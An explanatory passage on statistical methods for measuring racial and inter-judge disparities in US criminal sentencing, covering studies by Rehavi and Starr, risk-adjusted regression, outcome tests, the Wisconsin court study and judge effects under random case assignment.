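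Rehavi and Starr tried to avoid both post-treatment bias and selection by following each case from arrest, using linked records from the US Marshals, federal prosecutors, the federal courts and the Sentencing Commission. Their main sample contains 36,659 Black and White men, all US citizens, arrested in fiscal years 2006 to 2008 for violent, property, weapons or regulatory offenses. They left out drug cases because the charging records did not include the drug quantity, which often determines the minimum sentence.

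They adjusted for the arrest offense, sorted into 134 types, and for whether the investigation had several targets, rather than for the conviction or the guideline range. They then added criminal history, followed by age, education and court district. They kept people who were not charged or not convicted in the sample and counted their prison time as zero.

They used quantile regression, which compares a chosen point in the distribution of sentences, such as the median, among defendants with the same recorded facts. This largely avoids the trouble with zeros and logarithms. Rehavi and Starr counted every outcome without prison as one month, but the median stays the same if these outcomes count as a tenth of a month instead, because they remain at the bottom of the distribution. They also ran an ordinary regression in plain months. Converting their log estimates to percentages gives these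 gaps between Black and White men:

| Adjusted for | Gap at the median | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 106% | 26.8 months |
| Arrest offense, several targets | 40% | 14.5 months |
| Also criminal history | 14% | 9.6 months |
| Also age, education and district | 9% | 6.9 months |
| Also a mandatory minimum in the first charges | 4% | 3.8 months |

The first four rows show how large omitted-variable bias can be, since most of the raw gap disappears once the model includes the arrest offense and criminal record. But each adjustment also depends on a judgment about whether it is legitimate. Adding criminal history alone reduces the median gap from 40 percent to 14 percent, so someone who thinks policing has distorted the records would not accept the lower figure as the whole disparity. The further drop to 9 percent comes mainly from adjusting for district. Black arrestees are concentrated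 in districts that sentence everyone more severely, and the 9 percent figure leaves out any disadvantage this causes.

The last row also adjusts for a charging decision. That would be a mistake in an estimate of the total gap, but the size of the drop indicates how much of the gap charging could account for. Black men's odds of facing a mandatory-minimum charge were 1.75 times those of White men with the same arrest offense, record and other characteristics. The chance was 7.5 percent for the average White arrestee and 12.4 percent for a comparable Black arrestee. In the regression in months, the difference in charging was 5.2 percentage points, and the charge was associated with about 60 extra months. Multiplying the two, as in the invented example, gives 3.1 months, close to half of the 6.9-month gap.

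The true share may be larger, because Rehavi and Starr assumed no mandatory minimum applied whenever the charging records were ambiguous, and so missed many minimums. When they used the Commission's more reliable record of whether a minimum applied at sentencing, the remaining gap at the median fell to about 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

Selection between federal arrest and conviction mattered little. Prosecutors charged about 98 percent of both Black and White men, and comparable men in the two groups were about equally likely to be convicted of more than a petty offense. Their chance of prison also did not differ once the model included the other facts. The Commission's 2023 study, by contrast, found most of the disparity in the choice between prison and probation. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they cover different years and crimes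 and adjust for different things.

The main weakness is the arrest offense, which only approximates what someone did. If Black men committed more serious versions of the same offense, prosecutors could have had good reasons for the harsher charges. Rehavi and Starr checked this in the cases where they had the arresting officers' notes. After they adjusted for whether the notes mentioned guns, drugs, child victims or several other signs of a serious crime, the gap in those cases was still about 6 percent. The criminal record was also missing for the tenth of the sample who never reached an ordinary sentencing. Even when Rehavi and Starr put every Black man with a missing record in the worst criminal-history category and every White man with a missing record in the best, a gap of about 5 percent remained.

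Bias in arrest reports could make the 9 percent estimate too low or too high. If officers exaggerate what Black suspects did, Black men will have done less than White men with the same arrest offense, and the estimate will be too low. It will be too high if officers understate what Black suspects did. Rehavi and Starr consider exaggeration more likely, based on research on policing, although most of that research concerns state and local police. They do not claim to have proved discrimination, but their results are a reason to look for it in charging decisions.

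### What "the effect of race" means

All these adjustments assume that race has an effect that can be isolated. Researchers can test a drug by giving it to randomly chosen patients, but they cannot assign a defendant's race. Some statisticians have concluded that race cannot be a cause in the sense that a drug can.

The most common response is to define the treatment as what the decision-maker perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, set out this view with the example of a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to bring charges. The effect of race is the average of

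decision if the prosecutor perceives a Black arrestee − decision if the prosecutor perceives a White arrestee

with everything else in the file the same. On this definition, the treatment happens at a particular moment. The charge comes after the prosecutor perceives the defendant's race but before the judge does. It is therefore a consequence of race in a study of prosecutors and a fixed fact of the case in a study of judges, which is why 7.2 months and zero can both be correct.

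Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that perceiving race usually involves more than noticing a category. They cite experiments in which names associated with Black people led participants to form beliefs about the person's class and criminal record. If those beliefs are part of perceiving someone as Black, a study that holds them fixed removes some of the effect it is meant to measure. A researcher might still hold them fixed because they think acting on such beliefs is fair, but that is a moral position that needs a defense. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't reject statistical tests of discrimination, but they want researchers to say what they think race is and what fair treatment requires.

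This objection is weaker where the judge already has the facts. A presentence report states the defendant's record and education, so the judge has less to guess than an employer looking at a name. The objection is stronger for remorse or future danger, because judges must infer these and racial stereotypes can easily influence their inferences.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes a more radical argument. On the view that race is a social construct, slavery, segregation, immigration law and unequal access to jobs created the racial categories and gave them their meaning. Race then can't be separated from a person's circumstances, and comparing two people who are identical except for race reduces race to skin color and other outward signs. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that discrimination is not the "treatment effect of race". Calling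 a decision discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so detecting discrimination requires a moral theory as well as data.

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow also treat race as a bundle, but they think researchers can study it one "stick" at a time. For example, an experimenter could give judges presentence reports that differ only in the defendant's neighborhood. This would isolate the effect of neighborhood, but it wouldn't measure the effect of the whole bundle. A neighborhood and a prior arrest might each have little effect on a sentence alone but a large effect together, so the separate effects may not add up to the total. Kohler-Hausmann's account treats the bundle as a whole, but it gives an analyst no way to determine how many months of a sentence are due to race.

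Another method divides the effect of race on the sentence by route. An analyst draws a diagram with arrows from race to the charge, the record and the sentence, decides which routes are fair, and estimates the effect along each. In the charging example, the whole 7.2-month effect passes through the charge, and race has no direct effect on the judge's decision. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out that this method still begins by switching race between Black and White at the top of the diagram. Kohler-Hausmann's objection therefore still applies, although the method does make the analyst state which routes count as unfair.

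Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects an assumption that both sides share, namely that a causal effect of race must hold everything else equal. The treatment is still what the decision-maker encounters, but the two defendants can also differ in other ways. An "all-else-equal" effect compares a Black and a White defendant with the same charge, record and neighborhood. A "within-race" effect gives each group its own typical mix of these traits:

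average decision over Black defendants' mix − average decision over White defendants' mix

If judges received randomly assigned files like those in the charging example, the all-else-equal effect would be zero and the within-race effect would be 7.2 months. Leavitt also defines mixed effects, which hold some traits equal and let others vary with race. Mixed effects come closest to measuring unwarranted disparity. An analyst could let neighborhood and employment vary but hold the victim's injury and the defendant's role equal, because the law accepts those two as reasons for a longer sentence.

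Leavitt demonstrated the difference using a voting experiment by Zárate and colleagues, in which Hispanic adults rated a candidate after hearing a speech. The experimenters varied whether the candidate was Hispanic or White and, in the part Leavitt reanalyzed, whether the Spanish in the speech had a native or an American accent. On a scale from 0 to 1, both candidates scored 0.49 with the American accent. With the native accent, the Hispanic candidate scored 0.62 and the White one 0.63. The all-else-equal effect of the candidate's ethnicity was therefore close to zero. But among real candidates who had advertised in Spanish, 83 percent of the Hispanic ones and only 4 percent of the White ones used a native accent. Weighting the scores by those shares gave the Hispanic candidate an advantage of 0.10.

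A critic could reply that the voters were rewarding an accent regardless of the speaker's race, so calling this an effect of race stretches the term. The same objection applies to sentencing. If one group's robberies injure more people and judges punish injury evenly, the within-race effect will be above zero even though few people would call the judges biased. A mixed effect avoids this problem only if the analyst has already decided which traits are legitimate reasons for a longer sentence. Leavitt's framework does not specify these traits, and it assumes that each decision-maker sees randomly assigned files. Courts may assign cases to judges at random, but defendants' charges and criminal records are not randomly assigned, so applying the method to real sentences would require further assumptions about how those differences arose.

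## Comparing defendants who pose the same risk

Each adjustment so far has needed a separate argument about whether the factor is a legitimate reason for a longer sentence. Risk-adjusted regression, which Jung and colleagues propose, replaces these arguments with a single one. The analyst names the aim that could justify the decision, such as preventing crime, and estimates from the facts of each case how strongly that aim applies. If people with the same estimate get different decisions depending on their group, the method counts the difference as unjustified.

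### The method step by step

Jung and colleagues explain the method using police searches in New York. An officer who has stopped a pedestrian may frisk them, meaning pat down their outer clothing, if the officer believes they have a weapon. The method describes each stop with these symbols:

- A is the decision: 1 if the officer frisked the person and 0 if not.
- C is the person's racial group. White people are group 1, the reference group, and j stands for any other group.
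- X is all the information the officer had when deciding.
- W is 1 if the person had a weapon and 0 if not, whether or not the officer looked.
- R is the person's risk, the probability of a weapon given that information: R = Pr(W = 1 | X).

The analyst first estimates R by training a model on the people officers frisked, since only their W is known, and then applying it to everyone. The model uses all recorded information, including facts closely tied to race, because a fact changes the estimate only if it helps predict weapons. An earlier draft, *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018), gives a reason to include even protected traits. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a reoffending model that ignores sex will overstate women's risk and skew the comparison.

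The analyst then runs a regression of the decision on group and risk alone:

Pr(A = 1 | C = j, R) = β_j + β_R × R

Here β_R is how much the chance of a frisk rises with risk, and β_j sets the level for group j. The measure of disparate impact is d_j = β_j − β_1. If d_j is 0.10, officers frisked members of group j 10 percentage points more often than White people who were equally likely to have a weapon. A positive d_j doesn't establish that anyone intended to discriminate.

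The last step deals with errors in R, which are inevitable because the records contain only part of what the officer saw. The analyst supposes that the estimated risks miss the true ones by at most ε on average:

average of |estimated R − true R| ≤ ε

An algorithm then finds the smallest and largest d_j that errors of this size would allow. If the smallest is above zero, such errors can't account for the whole gap.

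### What the police stops showed

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million stops that New York police made between 2008 and 2011. They trained the risk model on stops from the first two years and measured disparities in the 1.2 million stops from the last two. Officers frisked 44 percent of the White people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people. They found a weapon in 1.7 percent of frisks.

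| Adjusted for | Extra chance of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 to 14 percentage points |
| Every recorded factor | 3 to 4 points |
| Estimated risk only | About 15 points |

The gap in the second row is so small because of included-variable bias. That regression adjusts for facts such as "furtive movements", which are correlated with race but predict weapons poorly. The gap in the last row is larger than the raw gap because the White people officers stopped were more likely to have a weapon, yet less likely to be frisked.

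To find a plausible ε, Jung and colleagues deleted 20 yes-or-no items about what had prompted the stop and re-estimated everyone's risk. This changed the estimates by 0.7 percentage points on average, which is 44 percent of the rate at which frisks found weapons. With errors that large, the gap would still be at least 7.5 points. This is a demanding test, but the officers may have noticed things that mattered more than any item on the form.

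A single d_j can also hide how the disparity varies with risk. Officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people among those at low risk, but the reverse was true among those at high risk. Which group appears worse off therefore depends on how the analyst averages over risk. Similarly, if a court were harsher on low-risk Black defendants and on high-risk White defendants, the average gap might be close to zero.

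### A sentence has several aims

A frisk has one purpose, and the officer immediately learns whether the person had a weapon, but a sentence has several purposes. *Judging Disparities* (Ash and Marangon, 2024), a study of Wisconsin courts, recounts that the state's Supreme Court listed protection of the community, punishment, rehabilitation and deterrence in *State v. Gallion* (2004). A risk score mainly concerns the first of these. The others are omitted payoffs, meaning benefits the decision-maker cares about but the model leaves out.

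Suppose a court's judges sentence a group of defendants who all have a 30 percent risk of reoffending. They imprison 80 percent of those who committed a serious crime and 20 percent of those who committed a minor one. If 60 percent of the Black defendants and 40 percent of the White defendants committed the serious crime, the judges will imprison 56 percent of the Black defendants and 44 percent of the White defendants. Risk-adjusted regression would show an unjustified 12-percentage-point gap, even though the seriousness of a crime is an accepted reason for prison and the judges applied it evenly.

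Omitted payoffs can also hide a disparity. Youth usually raises a person's estimated risk, but a judge may think a young defendant is less to blame and impose a shorter sentence. If one group's defendants are younger, the regression will predict harsher sentences for them than judges actually impose. The leniency for youth could then cancel out a racial penalty.

An analyst could try to fix this by adding the seriousness of the crime to the regression alongside R, but the usual measure of seriousness is the charge, which race may already have affected. Analysts also cannot train a model to estimate deserved punishment as R estimates risk, because nothing that happens after sentencing shows whether a crime deserved five years, the way a search shows whether there was a weapon.

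Even as a measure of public safety, R is less suitable for sentencing than for frisks, because a frisk doesn't change whether a person has a weapon, while the chance of reoffending depends partly on the sentence. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 percent chance of reoffending on probation, and a year in prison would lower it to 35 percent for one and 15 percent for the other. They pose the same risk on probation, but a judge concerned only with safety has much more reason to imprison the second.

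Jung and colleagues limit their method to decisions with a measurable outcome, but for most sentencing decisions no measurable outcome covers all the aims. The method fits best where the rules base the decision on risk. Virginia's program of alternatives to prison for defendants with low risk scores comes close. Elsewhere, a risk-adjusted gap is the disparity that would be unjustified if public safety were the only aim.

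### Judges decide whose outcomes can be seen

A judge sends one burglar to prison for ten years and gives another probation. Only the second has a chance to commit another burglary in the next two years, so nobody can check whether the first would have done so if released. This is called the selective labels problem, because researchers can observe an outcome such as reoffending only for people the judge released.

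Selective labels distort a risk model when judges act on facts that are missing from the records. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, but half have relatives who will supervise them. If released, 20 percent of this half would reoffend, compared with 60 percent of the rest. The judge learns about the relatives and releases only the defendants who have this support. A model trained on the released defendants will estimate a 20 percent risk for everyone with that file, while the true average is 40 percent.

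If a court assigns cases at random, lenient judges offer a partial solution. Every judge receives a similar mix of defendants, so a judge who released everyone would reveal the average risk. No judge does that, but researchers can extrapolate from those who come closest. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used this approach to study pretrial release decisions in New York City. The outcome was misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

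A group's average risk is enough for this comparison. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 White defendants, and 14 of those released commit misconduct. The extrapolation indicates that 30 of the 100 would have done so if the judge had released them all. The judge has therefore released 14 of the 30 who would commit misconduct (47 percent) and 56 of the 70 who would not (80 percent). Repeating the calculation for Black defendants makes it possible to compare release rates for Black and White defendants who would have behaved the same way.

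In New York, the release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for White defendants than for Black defendants. By the study's most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of that gap remained after the researchers accounted for misconduct in this way. Also adjusting for criminal history, type of crime and other recorded facts would have removed another 0.7 points, which the researchers attribute to included-variable bias.

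These bail results are based on a broader definition of disparate impact than risk-adjusted regression is. They compare defendants by how each would actually behave if released, which no judge can know in advance. Suppose a judge estimates risk as accurately as the evidence allows and detains everyone above a cutoff. If a larger share of Black defendants have high estimates, a Black defendant who would have stayed out of trouble is more likely to be above the cutoff than a White defendant who would have done the same. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull count that as disparate impact. Risk-adjusted regression shows no gap, because the judge treats defendants with the same estimated risk the same way.

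Extrapolation is harder at sentencing, where no judge is lenient about the most serious crimes. The New York study could extrapolate from bail judges with high release rates, but few judges would give probation for an armed robbery, and none may give it for a murder.

### Rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime

Most risk models for defendants are trained on new arrests or convictions because nobody records every crime. Suppose 40 percent of each of two groups will commit another crime, and police catch half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other. The rearrest rates will be 20 and 10 percent, so a model trained on rearrests will rate the more heavily policed group as twice as risky. If judges follow that model and imprison this group more often, a regression that adjusts for predicted risk will show no disparity.

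Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They argue for treating people with similar risks alike, but acknowledge that this requires measuring risk well. The problem is worst for low-level offenses such as minor drug use, where police arrest Black and White people at different rates for the same behavior. Researchers often predict arrests for violent crime instead, because they believe those arrests match actual offending more closely. But a model that predicts only violent crime omits most of the offenses a judge might want to prevent when sentencing a shoplifter.

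Label bias also complicates the advice to estimate risk from all recorded information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding a fact can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of crime worse. For example, if police patrol a defendant's neighborhood heavily, living there raises the chance of arrest even for someone who is no more likely to offend than people elsewhere. A model trained on arrests that includes neighborhood will score that person as higher risk.

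Arrest rates also change over time. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023) trained models on an older birth cohort and used them to predict arrests between ages 19 and 24 in a younger one. Even when the models included earlier arrests, the actual arrest rate rose by only about 6 or 7 points for each 10-point rise in predicted risk. A sentencing study that covers a decade or more may therefore need to check its risk score separately for different birth years.

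### Do released members of one group reoffend less?

The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test, which compares how decisions turn out. If judges give Black defendants probation only when they seem exceptionally safe, a smaller share of Black than White probationers should reoffend. The analyst doesn't need to estimate each person's risk or know what the judge knew about each case.

But the average can mislead even when judges apply one standard to everyone. Suppose a court gives probation to every defendant whose risk of reoffending is below 40 percent and sends everyone else to prison:

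| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% risk | 20 | 45 |
| 30% risk | 60 | 45 |
| 60% risk | 20 | 10 |
| Given probation | 80 | 90 |
| Share of probationers who reoffend | 25% | 20% |

Black probationers reoffend less because more of them are far below the cutoff, but the outcome test wrongly suggests that the court held them to a stricter standard. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality because the average includes people who are far from the margin of the decision. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) analyzed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and concluded that infra-marginality can make the test's results misleading with real data too.

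The proper comparison is between people at the margin, who in this court all have a risk of 30 percent. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2017), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, located such people using bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia who received cases more or less at random. Suppose one judge releases 60 of every 100 White defendants, and 10 of them are rearrested. A slightly more lenient judge with the same mix of cases releases 70, and 14 of them are rearrested. The ten extra releases add four rearrests, so the risk at the margin is 40 percent.

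In the 2017 draft, among defendants whom judges were only just willing to release, White defendants were 19.8 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be rearrested before their case ended. Judges apparently required Black defendants to pose a lower risk before releasing them. Average rearrest rates among all released defendants pointed, if anything, to bias against White defendants. The evidence suggested that judges relied on stereotypes that exaggerated the danger of releasing Black defendants. Comparing defendants at the margin of release can't detect disparities that arise from accurate predictions, so the later New York study measured disparate impact instead.

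*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) offers a method that needs neither random assignment nor detailed records. It compares both how often each group gets probation and how often each group's probationers reoffend. If judges give a group probation less often and its probationers also reoffend less, the judges are applying a stricter cutoff to that group. In the invented court, Black defendants get probation more often, so the combined test correctly gives no evidence against the judges. If the court instead gave Black defendants probation only when their risk was below 20 percent, 45 would get it and 10 percent of them would reoffend. Both comparisons would then correctly indicate a stricter cutoff.

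Gaebler and Goel prove that agreement between the comparisons is conclusive if one group's share of the people at each level of risk only rises or only falls as risk increases. In the invented court, the Black share falls from 69 percent at the lowest risk to 33 percent at the highest. The condition can fail when one group's risks are more spread out, for example because judges have better information about its members. The condition held approximately in data on lending, law school, police stops and defendants awaiting trial, and simulations indicated that the test still works despite violations of the size Gaebler and Goel found.

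The combined test can show the direction of a double standard but not its size, and it works only for yes-or-no decisions, not for sentence length. It also assumes that the recorded outcome accurately reflects behavior. If police watch Black probationers more closely, their rearrest rate will rise, which can hide a stricter standard for Black defendants. The test can also fail when judges have goals other than reducing risk, because a judge who imprisons people for serious crimes regardless of risk isn't using the risk cutoff that the test assumes.

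### A million cases in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin study applies a machine-learned risk score to sentencing itself. Ash and Marangon collected 1,029,314 criminal cases filed between 2005 and 2017, which 564 judges handled in 72 counties. The main outcome was incarceration, which judges imposed in 48 percent of cases with Black defendants and 37 percent of cases with White defendants.

To estimate risk, they trained a model that combines many small decision trees to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years of release. It used the defendant's sex, type of offense, number of earlier offenses of each type, age at judgment and age at first offense. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, the model gave the reoffender the higher score about 70 percent of the time. In the tenth of cases with the highest scores, around 70 percent of defendants reoffended,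 compared with under 20 percent in the tenth with the lowest scores.

The analysis kept the roughly 894,000 cases with Black or White defendants. It compared defendants in the same county and year, then added the severity of the most serious charge and finally sorted defendants into 20 bands by risk. The gaps below are for cases before White judges:

| Adjusted for | Extra chance of incarceration for Black defendants |
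|---|---|
| County and year | 4.1 percentage points |
| Also charge severity | 6.3 points |
| Also risk band | 5.1 points |
| Also the individual judge | 5.1 points |

The gap grows when the model includes charge severity, so the mix of charges had been hiding part of it. Risk then accounts for about a fifth of the 6.3 points. Unlike a regression that adjusts only for risk, this model also adjusts for the charge, which partly addresses the omitted payoffs because defendants facing more serious charges may deserve more punishment. But it leaves out any disparity that prosecutors created when they chose the charge.

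Most of these courts assign cases to judges at random or nearly so. Random assignment helps when comparing judges, but it doesn't make Black and White defendants alike, so the meaning of the five-point gap depends on how well the charge and the score account for differences between them. The score leaves out employment and education, which *Gallion* allows judges to consider, as well as remorse and the harm to the victim. It is also based on the court system's own records, so any bias in arrests can affect it. The gap is good evidence of a disparity that recorded charges and predicted reoffending don't explain, but weaker evidence that judges treated equivalent cases differently.

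Selective labels are another concern because the researchers could observe reoffending only for people sentenced to less than two years. They retrained the model on cases from the two most lenient judges in each court and year, and the main results barely changed. They also checked whether the judges were just following COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that Wisconsin courts began using in 2012, and found similar results in cases from before 2011.

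Judges' decisions followed the risk score only loosely. With all controls included, a defendant whose score was one standard deviation higher was 1.9 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated. Experienced judges responded somewhat more strongly than others. The weak response could mean that judges predict reoffending poorly, but it could also mean that they were punishing the crime or acting on facts the model lacked.

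The study's most surprising result is that the gap between Black and White defendants was about 6 points wider before Black judges than before White ones, once the analysis accounted for each judge's overall harshness. Without that adjustment, the difference was about 2 points and not statistically significant. In their July 2024 version, Ash and Marangon report that the effect is concentrated among judges who hear mostly Black defendants. They suggest that these judges may punish members of their own group more severely because they feel that the crimes damage the group's reputation. This explanation is less certain than the pattern because the data don't measure motive, and the study included few Black judges.

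## Comparing judges who hear similar cases

The racial gap in Wisconsin was hard to interpret because Black and White defendants' cases may differ in ways that aren't in the records. Comparing judges is easier in courts that assign cases at random, because each judge then gets a similar mix of cases, even on facts that nobody recorded.

### What random assignment makes possible

Suppose a clerk randomly divides 1,000 cases between two judges. Some defendants injured their victims and some are deeply sorry, but the records mention neither. Both judges will probably get roughly equal numbers of each. If one judge's sentences then average 40 months and the other's 34, and the gap is too large to be luck, the difference in judges caused it. Researchers call this a judge effect, and they can measure it without knowing who was injured or how sorry anyone was.

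The method compares judges only with each other, so it can't show which judge's sentences are closer to the right ones, and it misses any bias that all the judges share.

Without random assignment, researchers have to compare cases that look alike on paper and attribute any remaining differences in sentences to the judges. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, criticize a 1991 Sentencing Commission study that used this method. The Commission sorted cases by the factors in the federal guidelines and found that sentences for similar cases varied less once the guidelines were in force. But judges who follow the guidelines will give similar sentences to cases that the guidelines treat as similar, even if those cases differ in other important ways.

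Some federal courts have taken elaborate precautions to prevent tampering with the random assignment of cases to judges. Clerks drew judges' names from a deck of cards, sometimes shuffled in the dark or sealed with wax, or pulled envelopes from a spinning hopper. Many courts switched to software in the 1990s.

### What can break the comparison

Some cases are not assigned at random. Senior judges, who are semi-retired and have smaller caseloads, can often choose their cases. In Massachusetts, a senior judge may decline all criminal cases. Other courts send certain types of case to particular judges, or send a new case to a judge who already has a related one. If one judge receives all 20 members of a drug ring through a single random assignment, an analyst who counts it as 20 assignments will be too confident that the judge is harsh. Anderson and colleagues avoided part of this problem by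 keeping one randomly chosen defendant from each case.

A fair comparison also requires that the judges sat in the same courthouse at the same time, since a judge who retired in 2003 could never have drawn the same case as one who started in 2008.

Researchers can check whether cases were randomly assigned by comparing defendant traits that were fixed before assignment. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, compared judges' defendants by sex, age, race, number of dependents and whether they had finished high school, then dropped every courthouse where these traits differed between judges by more than chance would explain. Defendants in the remaining courthouses could still differ between judges in unrecorded ways, but if cases had been steered to particular judges, the recorded traits would often differ too.

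Even perfectly random assignment doesn't isolate a judge's sentencing preferences. Cohen and Yang (2018), in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, point out that prosecutors know who the judge is when they negotiate a plea, so they can adapt their charges and offers. If a prosecutor insists on a charge with a five-year minimum when the judge is lenient, but accepts a lesser charge when the judge is strict, both judges may give 60 months for the same conduct. The judge effect is then correctly zero, because the assignment didn't change the sentence. But the two judges might have chosen very different sentences if the prosecutor had made the same offer in front of both. Adjusting for the charge won't reveal their preferences, because the charge itself depends on which judge was assigned.

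The same reasoning applies to which defendants are in the sample. If one judge dismisses more of the weak cases than another, the cases that judge has left to sentence will be stronger on average. Clerks assign cases at random before anyone knows which will end in conviction, so Anderson and colleagues kept acquittals and dismissals in the sample and counted them as sentences of zero months.

### Why raw averages exaggerate the spread

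The usual model has three parts:

sentence = case factors + judge effect + error

The case factors include at least the courthouse and the year. With random assignment, analysts don't need to add the type of crime or the defendant's record, but doing so can make the estimates more precise. The error is everything else that affects the sentence. Analysts often assume that judge effects follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of σ. If σ is 5 months, a judge who is one standard deviation harsher than average adds 5 months to a sentence.

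The standard deviation of judges' raw averages overstates σ, because some judges draw unusually serious cases by luck. If the true σ is 4 months, sentences vary around each judge's own average with a standard deviation of 50 months, and every judge has 100 cases, then luck moves each judge's average by about 50/√100 = 5 months. Variances from independent sources add, so the raw averages have a variance of 4² + 5² = 41 and a standard deviation of 6.4 months instead of 4. To recover the true spread, the analyst subtracts the variance due to luck (41 − 25 = 16) and takes the square root.

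Luck also distorts the estimate for each individual judge, and the remedy is to pull that judge's average toward the court's. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

estimated judge effect = w × (judge's average − court's average)

w = σ² / (σ² + error variance / number of cases)

Here w is 16/(16 + 25) = 0.39, so a judge whose sentences average 10 months above the court's gets an estimated effect of 3.9 months. With 400 cases instead of 100, w rises to 0.72 and the estimate to 7.2 months, because a high average over that many cases is less likely to be due to luck. The shrunken estimates are good guesses about individual judges, but they vary less than the true effects, so an analyst describing the whole court should report σ.

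The distortion can be large in real data. In Anderson and colleagues' sample for 1986–87, the raw averages implied that two judges in the same office typically differed by 31 percent of the average sentence. When the researchers simulated identical judges by assigning each one random cases from the office, the typical difference was still 24 percent. With their full model, which estimates the spread of judge effects directly, it was 17 percent.

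Some researchers instead report the share of all variation in sentences that the judge accounts for. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, whose results Yang summarizes, put it at 2.3 percent before the guidelines and 1.2 percent several years after. The share is small because sentences range from probation to life, and much of that variation comes from differences in crimes and criminal records. If σ is 5 months and the overall standard deviation is 60 months, the judge accounts for only 0.7 percent of the variation, but a defendant who draws a harsh judge still serves months longer.

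### From the guidelines to *Booker*

Anderson and colleagues examined whether the federal sentencing guidelines had reduced differences between judges' sentences. From more than 285,000 cases between July 1981 and December 1993, they kept 77,201 from 26 court offices where the mix of offenses was similar enough across judges to suggest that cases were assigned at random.

In 1986–87, just before the guidelines, the typical difference between two judges was 17 percent, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93 it was 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank less in months than in percentage terms because the average sentence had grown from 29 months to 35.

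A drop of this size is unlikely to be chance, but the guidelines may not be the only cause. In 1986 Congress had enacted long mandatory minimums for drug crimes, which also limit judges, and judges applied the guidelines in only about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989. In the most cautious comparison, which followed the same judges from 1986–87 to 1989–90, the drop was about half as large and could have been chance. The study measured the sentences judges announced rather than time served. Before the guidelines, parole officials used their own grid to decide when to release prisoners, so time served may have depended less on the judge than the sentence did.

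Yang studied sentencing before and after *Booker* made the guidelines advisory in January 2005, linking 636,063 federal cases from fiscal years 2000 to 2009 to the judges who decided them. The analysis used the 270,334 cases from 163 courthouses that passed the test for random assignment. The table shows the effect of being assigned a judge one standard deviation from the average, after adjusting for the offense, the guideline offense level, criminal history and demographics.

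| Period | Prison term | Prison term, no mandatory minimum charged | Chance of a sentence below the guideline range |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 to April 2003 | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.8 points |
| May 2003 to January 2005, under a law restricting lenient sentences | 4.0 months | 3.2 months | 4.3 points |
| January 2005 to November 2007, after *Booker* | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | 5.4 points |
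| December 2007 to September 2009, after rulings that weakened appeals | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 6.7 points |

Yang concludes that disparities between judges doubled after the guidelines became advisory. They did double if the comparison starts in 2000, but about half of the increase came before *Booker*, under a 2003 law that gave judges less freedom. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the spread in prison terms was about the same at the end as it had been under that law. Prison terms alone are therefore weak evidence that *Booker* increased disparities. The last column, which covers judges' rates of sentencing below the range, fits that explanation better. Those rates moved slightly closer together under the 2003 law, then further apart as the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom.

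Yang's 5.3 months is a standard deviation, while Anderson and colleagues reported the typical difference between two judges. If judges follow a bell curve, two chosen at random differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so 5.3 months corresponds to a difference of about 6 months. That figure is still not directly comparable with the earlier 3.9 months, because Yang left out people who got probation and adjusted for more facts.

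National figures also don't show how much courthouses differ. Yang describes a study by Ryan Scott of ten judges in Boston, where the sentences of lenient and harsh judges came to differ by more than two years in cases without a mandatory minimum. The gap grew more in Boston than in the average court. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research center at Syracuse University, compared more than 800 federal judges using sentences from fiscal years 2007 to 2011. According to Yang, TRAC found statistically significant, unexplained differences between judges in over half of the courthouses it studied. That is good evidence that the problem is widespread, but a count of significant results doesn't measure how large the differences are. Significance also depends on the number of cases, so a small difference in a busy courthouse can be significant when a larger one in a quiet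 courthouse is not.

### Does the racial gap depend on the judge?

Random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of Black and White defendants. Suppose Black defendants' crimes in some court were slightly more serious in ways the records omit. If all the judges treat seriousness alike, this adds the same amount, say three months, to each judge's measured racial gap. One judge might then have a gap of eight months and another a gap of three. Both gaps are three months too large, but the missing facts can't explain the five-month difference between them.

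Cohen and Yang used this idea to compare judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents. They had 546,916 federal cases from fiscal years 1999 to 2015 and about 1,400 judges. In simplified form, they calculated:

(Black average − non-Black average, Republican appointees) − (Black average − non-Black average, Democratic appointees)

After adjustment for criminal history, type of offense and other facts, the racial gap in sentences was 3.0 months wider under Republican appointees than under Democratic appointees. Republican appointees also gave women 2.0 months less, relative to men, than Democratic appointees did.

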